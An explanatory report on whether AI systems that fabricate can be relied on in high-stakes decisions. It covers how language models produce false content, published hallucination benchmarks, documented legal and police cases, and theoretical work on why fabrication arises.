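# Can AI systems that fabricate be trusted in high-stakes public and commercial decisions?

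## What is AI fabrication, and how does it enter a decision?

AI fabrication is specific false content that an artificial intelligence system presents as fact, without support in its source material or in the world. It may be a court case that never existed or a symptom that a patient never mentioned. The systems discussed here are large language models, which power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Researchers usually call fabrication "hallucination", though many use that word more loosely for any false or unsupported output.

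Hospitals, public bodies, newsrooms and employers now use language models in work that leads to high-stakes decisions. A decision is high-stakes if an error in it can seriously harm a person's health, liberty, livelihood, rights or reputation, or mislead the public. Some people conclude that because these models fabricate, nobody should rely on them in high-stakes work.

### How a language model produces text

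A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. CSET's *The surprising power of next word prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the basic operation: the model receives a prompt, calculates what is most likely to come next and produces a completion. More exactly, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then selects one, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of single steps:

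P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each x is a token, and the vertical bar means "given". The formula has no term for truth. The model produces a true sentence when the true continuation is also probable.

The probabilities come from training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the main stages as preparing the data, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in huge amounts of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Post-training then shapes the model's answers, for instance to make them more useful or safer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the pre-training text carries no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from.

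That is enough for spelling, which follows consistent patterns, and large models seldom misspell. It is not enough for a birthday. Take two invented prompts. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". After "The pharmacist Edith Marlow was born on", it may spread thinly over hundreds of dates, because the training text mentioned this person once or never. The software can still select a date, and the finished sentence has the same grammar and the same assured tone as the one about Paris. A reader sees the date but not the thin spread of probability behind it. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of its own researchers, the chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. (Kalai and colleagues have built a statistical theory on this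 difference between patterned and arbitrary facts.)

A model also predicts each token from the preceding text, including any false tokens it has produced. After it invents a case name, the most likely continuation is a court, then a year, then a holding that fits. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, describe this tendency as a snowball, in which a model elaborates on a flawed premise and so keeps the text coherent. Detail is therefore poor evidence that a model's output is true, although readers tend to take it as a sign of knowledge in a human writer.

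Many current systems search the web or work through a problem at length before they answer. These steps reduce false statements, but the systems still generate the answer one token at a time.

### What counts as a fabrication

Researchers have no settled definition of hallucination. Kim and colleagues audited the text-based papers with the word in their titles at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Others counted a model's expressions of uncertainty as hallucinations, along with its false assertions. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which about 40% of researchers preferred the word "fabrication".

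*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, divides hallucinations into failures of factuality, where the text conflicts with knowledge of the world, and failures of faithfulness, where it departs from the material in the prompt. It lists a form of fabrication under each heading. A text can fail one test and pass the other. For example, if a model summarises an interview and adds a remark that the speaker never made, the summary is unfaithful to the interview even if the remark is sensible.

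Other faults can do as much harm as fabrication and need different checks. Suppose a clinic uses a language model to turn recorded consultations into notes for the patient's file.

If an AI-written note of a medical consultation includes "chest pain since March" when nobody mentioned chest pain, that statement is a fabrication. A checker can find it by comparing each statement in the note with the recording of the consultation.

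Another note leaves out the patient's allergy to penicillin. This is an omission, an error in which a relevant fact is missing from the output. Every sentence of the note may be true, so a checker has to start from the recording to find what is missing. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026), a study of summaries of sworn testimony, therefore treats omissions and unsupported claims separately and aims to bring both to a human reviewer's notice.

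Outdated information was once correct. For example, a model may give a drug dose that the health authority recommended until last year, when it lowered the dose. An old guideline supports the statement, and a newer source would correct it.

Bias may be invisible in any single output. If the notes describe women's pain more mildly than men's when the recordings are similar, each note can pass as a fair paraphrase, and only a comparison across many patients reveals the pattern.

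Deliberate deception depends on somebody's purpose. A clinic manager might record an examination that never took place in order to bill for it, and an AI system could fabricate the same sentence without any such purpose. Shao's *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025) distinguishes human falsehoods, which come from mistaken belief, bias or an intent to mislead, from hallucinations, which come from a model's statistical prediction without belief or communicative aim. Remedies aimed at a human deceiver's motives therefore don't work on AI fabrication, because there is no motive to change.

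Some cases fall between these kinds. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, which places a generated summary above search results, repeated as fact an April Fools' story about microscopic bees that power computers. Shao counts this as a hallucination. The output was false, but "fabrication" does not fit it well, because the claim came from a source and the system mistook satire for reporting.

A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know, but a test score can hide the difference between abstaining and guessing. OpenAI gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, using two models that it has since superseded. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A ranking by correct answers alone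 puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain. However, abstaining means giving fewer answers, and a model that always abstained would be useless, although it would never fabricate.

Grounding is the other common remedy. The developer or user gives the model source documents and instructs it to base its answer on them. In retrieval-augmented generation, a widely used method, software searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Grounding lets readers check the answer against specific documents, but the model may still go beyond them, and the documents may themselves be wrong, as with the April Fool's bees.

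### Three routes into a decision

A false sentence does no harm until a person or a piece of software acts on it. How that happens depends on the job an organisation has given the model. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers on human decisions with language models and identified 17 recurring roles, including making a prediction, offering a second opinion, applying criteria and preparing data for other software. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI, sorts systems into three broader groups, assistants, arbiters and managers, by their place in the chain of decision. The most important factor in tracing a fabrication is what stands between the model's output and the action, and there are three routes from one to the other.

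1. The system decides. A benefits office, for example, lets a model reject applications, and the letter goes out before any official has read the file.
2. The system recommends. A model suggests a diagnosis, and a doctor who has also seen the patient accepts or rejects it.
3. The system writes the record or the evidence. A model summarises the patient's history, and the doctor decides on the strength of the summary.

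On the first route, a fabrication takes effect unless other software stops it. On the second, a person with separate knowledge of the case can check the output against what they know. The value of that check depends on the workplace. In some of the decision-support systems covered by *From Tool to Agent*, organisations expected workers to start from the system's recommendation, which makes the second route similar to the first.

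In the third route, which looks the most modest, the model prepares material for a decision but neither makes the decision nor advises on it. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) includes professionals' accounts of ordinary uses, such as condensing a medical chart before a visit or drafting insurance authorisations for a clinician to review. A fabrication in this material appears as a fact about the case. It may pass through several hands and reach the person who decides with no sign that a model wrote it.

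In October 2025, for example, the British force West Midlands Police wrote a report for a safety advisory group, the local body that was considering whether supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match in Birmingham. The report described the club's most recent match in Britain as one against West Ham United in November 2023, which never took place. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, recounts that the chief constable denied any use of AI in the report, while another interviewee from the force traced the error to a search with Microsoft's Copilot. The chief constable later conceded the point in a letter to MPs, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. By Cooke's chronology, the group had already advised on 16 October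 that the supporters be banned, after oral briefings that did not contain the false match. The written report came eight days later, for a meeting that was to reconsider the question, so Computing's headline goes too far in putting the error "behind" the ban.

Most cases documented so far take this third route, and the fullest evidence comes from the courts. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a public database of such incidents, which held 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of them involve people who represent themselves. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) breaks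 down an earlier count, from April 2026, in which 803 of the 1,345 incidents involved self-represented litigants, 509 involved attorneys and 16 involved judges. In nearly all of them, the fabrication was in material submitted to the court.

In a few cases, fabrications have reached the decision itself. Charlotin lists an April 2026 Québec ruling that annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

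The third route's lead among documented cases does not prove that it leads among all cases. Charlotin includes only matters in which a court or tribunal addressed the use of AI in more than a passing reference, which leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* observes that such errors are comparatively easy to track in court because proceedings are public and lawyers face penalties for false claims. The opposing side also has a strong reason to look up citations. An automated refusal that cites an invented rule may never be read by anyone with the same motive.

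The number of cases Charlotin logged fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert.

### The argument under test

Reliance means acting on an output without establishing its truth independently. A nurse who checks every line of a generated note against the recording uses the note but does not rely on it. Reliance in this sense also asks for less than trust as many philosophers define it. With that term in place, the case against language models in high-stakes decisions runs as follows:

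1. Language models fabricate.
2. Nobody can fully explain why they do so, or say which outputs contain a fabrication.
3. Responsible reliance in a high-stakes decision requires such an explanation or, in its place, a dependable limit on error.
4. Present safeguards supply no such limit.

Therefore, nobody should rely on the outputs of language models in high-stakes decisions.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all four premises has to accept the conclusion. The third premise leaves two ways to justify reliance, and the second and fourth each rule one out. A critic needs to refute only one premise. For instance, a critic could show that some safeguard keeps false statements in discharge letters below a known and tolerable rate, but that would justify reliance only for discharge letters.

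AI developers lend the second premise some support. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) concedes that the company's developers do not understand how models do most of what they do. OpenAI rejects the idea that hallucinations are a mysterious glitch and holds that researchers understand the statistical mechanisms behind them. The two statements are compatible, because a person can know why a kind of error occurs without being able to identify the next instance of it.

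The argument's moral force depends on the third premise. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) makes a related argument, that a decision maker cannot credibly justify an outcome derived from facts that do not exist. By that reasoning, a low error rate is little comfort to the person whose case contains the error, because the reasons given for the decision refer to things that do not exist. The four-premise version is more lenient because it allows a dependable limit on error to substitute for an explanation.

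The argument's conclusion is also narrower than a ban, since it allows a model to be used for drafting or searching as long as someone confirms that the result is true before acting on it. Whether people in busy workplaces do this bears directly on the fourth premise. The following sections test the premises in turn.

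## How often do current models fabricate, and what do the published rates measure?

The argument's first premise, that language models fabricate, is true of every leading model of late 2026. The risk also depends on how often they fabricate, since a model that invented one fact in ten thousand would satisfy the premise too. Published hallucination rates differ enormously. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a rate of 4.2% for its new model GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported 51% for the same model.

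Both figures can be right, since they come from different tests. OpenAI's test is internal. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the company changed the figure to 2% on launch day and had restored 4.2% by the next evening. OpenAI described its changes to the launch figures as fixes. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the model's technical documentation does not give the number of test items. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the 4.2% is a percentage of. Artificial Analysis publishes its method, which makes its much larger number easier to interpret.

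### How AA-Omniscience works

The first version of the firm's test, AA-Omniscience, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated system drew the questions from authoritative sources, and they are meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The test is closed-book, meaning that the model receives no documents and cannot search. The model is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

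Another AI model then grades each response. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty counts as not attempted. The incorrect category is slightly broader than fabrication. For example, the grading instructions also mark "1.5" as incorrect when the full software version number is 1.5.0.

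Artificial Analysis calculates three figures from these grades:

Accuracy = correct / all questions

Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The net score does not penalize abstention, so a model that never answered would score 0. Only three of 36 models scored above zero when the test appeared in November 2025, so a model that never answered would have ranked fourth.

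The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining, among the questions it fails to get right. Because the rate excludes correct answers, it does not measure how often the model is wrong overall.

### From a hallucination rate to a number of errors

In late 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers a revised version of the test. At its maximum effort setting, which allows the most work before an answer, it had an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Out of every 100 questions, then:

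- It answered 79 correctly.
- It answered 12 incorrectly, since 79 − 12 = 67.
- It abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 9.
- Its hallucination rate was 12 / (12 + 9), or about 57%.

Artificial Analysis rounds the accuracy and the score, so the exact rate could lie anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

Reading 57% as the share of questions Fable got wrong would overstate its errors almost fivefold. The journalist Voss (2026) makes this mistake in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describing Google's model as "hallucinating at 4.2% on factual questions". Voss also reports that the model answered at least 45% of questions correctly, so it was wrong on at most 2.3% of all the questions.

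A hypothetical model with an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 4% would fail to answer 50 questions in 100 correctly. It would give wrong answers to 4% of those 50, or 2 questions, and would abstain or answer in part on the other 48. It would answer far fewer questions correctly than Fable but give a sixth as many wrong answers.

Which model is better depends on whether the user can check its answers. A pharmacist with a reference book gains most from accuracy, because the only harm from a wrong answer is the time spent looking it up. A patient at home with no such source has to rely on the model, and so needs to know how many of its answers are wrong. Excluding partial answers, 12 of the 91 answers Fable gives are wrong (13%), compared with 2 of 52 for the hypothetical model (4%).

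The hallucination rate becomes more useful when the questions are more obscure than those in the test. If a hospital asks about local procedures that were not in either model's training data, almost no answers will be correct. If each model guessed as readily as it did in the test, Fable would be wrong on more than half of the questions and the hypothetical model on about 4%.

The net score depends on a value judgement, because one correct answer cancels one wrong answer. If a wrong answer instead does *k* times as much harm as a correct answer does good, Fable scores 79 − 12*k* and the hypothetical model scores 50 − 2*k*, so Fable falls behind once *k* exceeds 2.9. A wrong drug dose could easily do more than three times as much harm as a right one does good. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might halve the penalty for wrong answers, which would suit trivia questions better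 than prescribing drugs.

### How far leading models differ

Google's Gemini 4 Argon closely matches the hypothetical model. The figures below are for version 1.1 of the test and come from the leaderboard and two Artificial Analysis articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). An asterisk marks a value derived from the published figures.

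| Model and effort setting | Date of figures | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Late 2026 | 79% | 57%* | 12%* |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 17 November 2026 | 65–79%* | 59% | 12–21%* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 28 October 2026 | 65%* | 50% | 17%* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 28 October 2026 | 58% | 11% | 4–5%* |
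| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 28 October 2026 | 48%* | 4% | 2%* |

The ranges for GPT-6.2 Astra follow from its place in the accuracy ranking, below Fable 5.2 and above every other model.

The two Gemini models gave far fewer wrong answers than the other three, but left more questions without a correct answer. In late October, Google offered both only to selected users. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate also varied with the effort setting, from 4% at medium to 11% at high, so an organisation that tests a model at one setting and uses it at another may get a different pattern of errors. Fable's figures include a fallback to a second model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how this worked in tests of an earlier Fable, where Claude Opus 4.8 retried the questions that Fable refused.

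These percentages don't measure how often models err in everyday use. The questions are harder than most that people ask, which raises the number of wrong answers. The instruction to admit ignorance probably lowers it, but few users give a similar instruction. All the questions in the first version were in English, and many of the sources came from English-speaking countries. Overall results can also hide differences between fields. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus did best on law and xAI's Grok 4 did best on health.

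### When the model has the documents

Many professional tasks require a model to work from supplied documents, and closed-book tests are a poor guide to these tasks because the errors arise differently. In a closed-book test, the model may guess at a fact it has not learned. When it summarises a contract, the facts are in the prompt, but it may attach one party's duty to the other or fill a gap with a clause that such contracts usually contain. Wide knowledge does not prevent these errors and could even encourage them, if the model replaces an unusual term with the customary one.

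Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* tests models on 120 unpublished legal tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. In a typical task, the model receives an internal memo and the contracts of a firm that is up for sale, and must write a report on the clauses that limit a change of ownership. Three AI models judge the report against a list of criteria, and a separate check compares it with the source documents. Work that contains a "material" hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, receives no credit, even if it meets every criterion.

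| Model (all at max effort) | Closed-book hallucination rate | Material hallucinations per legal task | Criteria met | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | 0.03 | 90.6% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | 0.05 | 91.5% | 11.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 0.06 | 93.8% | 15.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57% | 0.75 | 91.0% | 7.2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 guess about equally often on AA-Omniscience, but in the legal work Fable produced twelve times as many material hallucinations, about 90 across 120 tasks compared with 7 for Astra. These rates are per task, not per statement, so a model that writes longer reports has more chances to err. The three OpenAI models differ by a handful of cases, which may be due to chance.

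GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 0.06 material hallucinations per task, so at most 6% of its reports contained one. Since 85% of its work failed to earn full credit, most of those failures must have come from unmet criteria, such as a missing point. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model in the top 15, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task. A buyer who compared only the share of criteria met would have chosen Muse Spark.

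These counts depend on AI judges, so they leave out any fabrication the judges miss. Artificial Analysis found little sign that the judges favoured their own output, but that does not show how many hallucinations they miss. The results apply to legal documents, so clinical notes made from recorded speech need to be measured separately.

### Whether rates have fallen

Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the AA-Omniscience questions in October 2026, removing those that had become too easy or were already public, adding new ones and correcting others. Models score 2 points lower on average on version 1.1 than on version 1, so a fair comparison over time has to use a single version.

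The best net score on version 1 rose sharply in less than a year, from 4.8 in November 2025, for Claude 4.1 Opus. Artificial Analysis later ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33, and by the autumn of 2026 it ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44, at high effort. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, against 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its accuracy also rose by 4 points, so OpenAI did not lower the rate simply by making the model abstain more.

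Google's change looks even larger, although the two figures come from different versions. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on version 1, according to *Google’s Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, and Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% on version 1.1. The new questions are unlikely to explain a gap that large, because GPT-6 Astra had almost the same rate on both versions.

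Anthropic's models show that the hallucination rate can be a misleading measure of progress. On version 1, Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly, a hallucination rate of 48%. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% correctly in 2026, and its net score of 43 implies that it answered about 24% incorrectly, a hallucination rate of about 73%. The newer model made fewer errors, but its rate was about one and a half times as high because it gave wrong answers to a larger share of the questions it did not answer correctly, rather than declining to answer.

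Newer models do not always guess less. On version 1.1, the rate at maximum effort rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about two months later. The rate also rose from 4% for Argon to 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which came out within a month, and the share of all questions answered wrongly roughly doubled.

The record for grounded work is too short to show a trend. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (July 2026) reported that the best model, Claude Fable 5, earned full credit on 14.2% of tasks, but that version of the benchmark had no hallucination check and used a single judge. The firm warns against comparing that version's scores with those from version 1.1. Among OpenAI's models on version 1.1, material hallucinations per task rose from 0.03 for GPT-6 Astra to 0.06 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but fell from 0.09 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.05 for GPT-6.2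 Sol. Even the highest of these rates corresponds to only about 11 hallucinations in 120 tasks.

Omissions can also rise when fabrication falls. GPT-6.2 Sol produced fewer material hallucinations than its predecessor in the legal tasks, but it scored 14 points lower on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, which tests models on questions about software. Artificial Analysis found that the newer model was more likely to omit key facts from its answers.

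## How far can researchers explain why models fabricate?

The argument's second premise is that nobody can fully explain why language models fabricate, or say which outputs contain a fabrication. "Explain" can mean three things here:

1. saying why fabrication occurs at all
2. saying what caused one particular false output
3. saying which future outputs will be false

Researchers who succeed at one of these may still fail at the others. Epidemiologists know that smoking causes lung cancer, but they often cannot tell whether it caused a particular patient's tumour, or which smokers will fall ill.

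### Why pre-training produces false statements

Researchers have made the most progress on why fabrication occurs at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pre-training pushes models towards making false statements, even if the training text contains none. They do this by showing that a model that is bad at telling valid text from errors must also generate errors. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI.

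The proof starts with a finite set of plausible texts, some valid and the rest errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. A pre-trained model assigns each text a probability, and its generative error rate is the total probability it assigns to errors.

Kalai and colleagues then use the same model as a classifier. Half of the texts in the classification test come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. If |E| is the number of possible errors, the classifier accepts a text when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. With |V| as the number of valid texts, the result is:

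generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 holds for both of the mistakes a classifier can make:

- It may accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates an accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
- It may reject a valid text. Valid texts fill only half of the test, so the rejected ones make up twice as large a share of the training distribution. The model gives roughly that much probability to all the texts below the threshold, and whatever does not go to valid texts goes to errors.

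The two subtracted terms both concern the rejected texts. One of them, |V|/|E|, is the maximum total probability of valid texts below the threshold. It is small when wrong responses far outnumber valid ones. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is 2/364, or about 0.5%.

The other term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that the classifier would accept and the share of the training distribution it would accept. Pre-training tends to keep δ small, because if the two shares differed, scaling the probabilities of the accepted texts up or down would improve the model's predictions.

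If a classifier misjudges 10% of the test items about birthdays and δ is 1%, the model must generate errors at least 20% − 0.5% − 1% = 18.5% of the time.

### Facts that appear once

The misclassification rate is high for arbitrary facts, such as a birthday that never appears in the training data. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* explains that the trained model cannot depend on an unseen date, so we can imagine the date being picked after training ends. On average, the classifier then does no better than a coin toss. Doubling its misclassification rate of one half gives 1, so the model must err on roughly all the facts it has not seen.

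Developers cannot count the facts missing from their data, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. It is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to meet more new ones. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pre-trained model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

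The exact bound is slightly lower. With a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this bound, s is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. If s is 20% and there are a billion examples about birthdays, the bound is about 19% before subtracting δ. With a million examples, it drops to about 8% because the estimate of the unseen facts is less certain.

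Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple learner that nearly matches the bound. It memorises every fact it has seen and guesses at the rest, abstaining as often as abstentions appear in the training data.

The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors and takes the form of ideal dialogues, with questions from the same distribution as those users will ask. Kalai and colleagues call the assumption about the dialogues unrealistic, but expect even more errors when it fails. The theorem also assumes that each question has one correct answer and one way to write it, and that the answer to one question gives no clue to the answer to another.

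The bound also forces errors only when δ is small, which limits how far it applies to finished products. Developers can make δ large in post-training, for instance by teaching a model to abstain where it would otherwise guess.

Invented citations fit the theory less well than invented birthdays. Authors, publishers and other scholars mention most publications repeatedly, and few should therefore appear only once in the training data. Yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would. Court cases probably raise the same difficulty, because later judgments cite them repeatedly.

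A model that is poorly suited to its task can make errors even when it has ample data. For example, some older language models predicted each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so such a model cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If both prompts are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

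Faulty reasoning is another cause. In *HalluGuard*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026) attributed 89% of 3,499 errors on an instruction-following test to logical missteps and 11% to factual inaccuracies. On a set of mathematics problems, logical missteps accounted for 98% of errors. They use "hallucination" broadly, so many of these errors would not count as fabrications in this report, but their results show that a theory of rare facts explains only some of the ways models go wrong.

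### Why later training does not remove it

Post-training could teach models to abstain more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to do this while they judge models by accuracy. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring a point, whereas one that answers "I don't know" never scores.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

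*p* − L(1 − *p*)

This exceeds zero only when *p* is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 3, the threshold is 75%. At 80% confidence, answering earns 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, so it is better than abstaining. At 60%, answering loses 0.6 points on average. Plain accuracy sets L at 0, so any chance of being right justifies an answer. The net score in AA-Omniscience sets L at 1, which gives a threshold of 50%.

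Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for admitting ignorance. Even under WildBench's grading instructions, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

They also tested whether scoring affects the appeal of a simple safeguard, a consistency check. In February 2026 they asked four models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether the two answers were consistent. It gave the first answer if they were and abstained if they weren't. The researchers ran this with the plain questions and again with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. Each cell below gives the result without the check, then with it. An asterisk marks values derived from the published scores.

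| Model | Correct, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated* | Correct, "no penalty" stated | Score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

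With the plain questions, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Once the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested. (When the stated penalty was zero, abstaining made no sense, so the model used the extra step to choose the better of its two answers.)

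Telling a model the penalty for an error was not enough on its own. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

Instructions can change how often a model abstains. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, abstained on 63.2% of the plain questions and got 20.8% wrong. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, it abstained on 1.5% and got 76.7% wrong. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%.

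The experiment shows which safeguards a scoring rule would reward, but not that developers have rejected such safeguards because of benchmarks, or how much fabrication in current models is due to that choice. The explanation of how fabrication arises in pre-training is therefore better supported than the explanation of why it persists.

### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Some theorists go further and argue that no amount of training could eliminate fabrication. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a true function, where a computer could calculate both. They use learning theory to show that no language model can learn all such functions, and conclude that a model used as a general problem solver will inevitably hallucinate.

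OpenAI's reply is that a model can abstain, but abstaining leaves questions unanswered. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how much a system can answer without ever being wrong.

Imamura's example is a formal mathematical theory in which some statements are provable and others refutable. Suppose a program answers yes to every provable statement, no to every refutable one, and yes, no or "abstain" to everything else. Its yes answers would then form a computable set that separates the provable statements from the refutable ones. Logicians have proved that no such set exists for any consistent theory with enough arithmetic and a computable list of axioms. A program that never errs must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory proves or refutes. In simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, an algorithm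 can answer every question correctly.

Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result, not an estimate of how often real systems hallucinate. Whether a patient mentioned chest pain in a recorded consultation is a decidable question, so the theorem does not prevent a system from always answering it correctly.

Other theoretical results are narrower than the word "inevitable" suggests. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a model's combined output is more confident than its components justify, but not that the output must be false. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, reports that a learner can avoid hallucination if the facts belong to a class of finite VC dimension, which roughly means that the class can fit only a limited number of arbitrary labels. Random birthdays are hard because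 they have a high VC dimension.

A system that must answer every possible question therefore cannot avoid fabricating, but one that may abstain can avoid it by answering fewer questions. None of these theorems sets a minimum rate of fabrication for discharge letters or benefit decisions.

### What caused a particular output

To explain a single fabrication, researchers have to look inside the model. Anthropic notes that a model performs billions of computations for every word it writes. The model's developers did not design those computations by hand.

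In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced some of these computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that each correspond to a concept. A group of "can't answer" features appeared to be active by default whenever a user asked a question. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known people and known answers suppressed that group, and the model answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the "can't answer" features stayed active and the model declined to answer. The researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport.

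The researchers also examined a fabrication they had not induced, in which the model attributed a famous paper to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who did not write it. Some of the features for known people and answers were weakly active. His familiar name probably suppressed the model's default refusal, even though the model lacked the specific fact. When the researchers strongly inhibited those features, the model eventually declined to answer.

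This comes close to a causal account of one false output, but it is incomplete. The interventions often had to be far stronger than the model's natural activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. *Do I Know This Entity?* reports similar signals for familiar and unfamiliar names. By changing them, researchers could make a model refuse questions about familiar people or invent details about unfamiliar ones.

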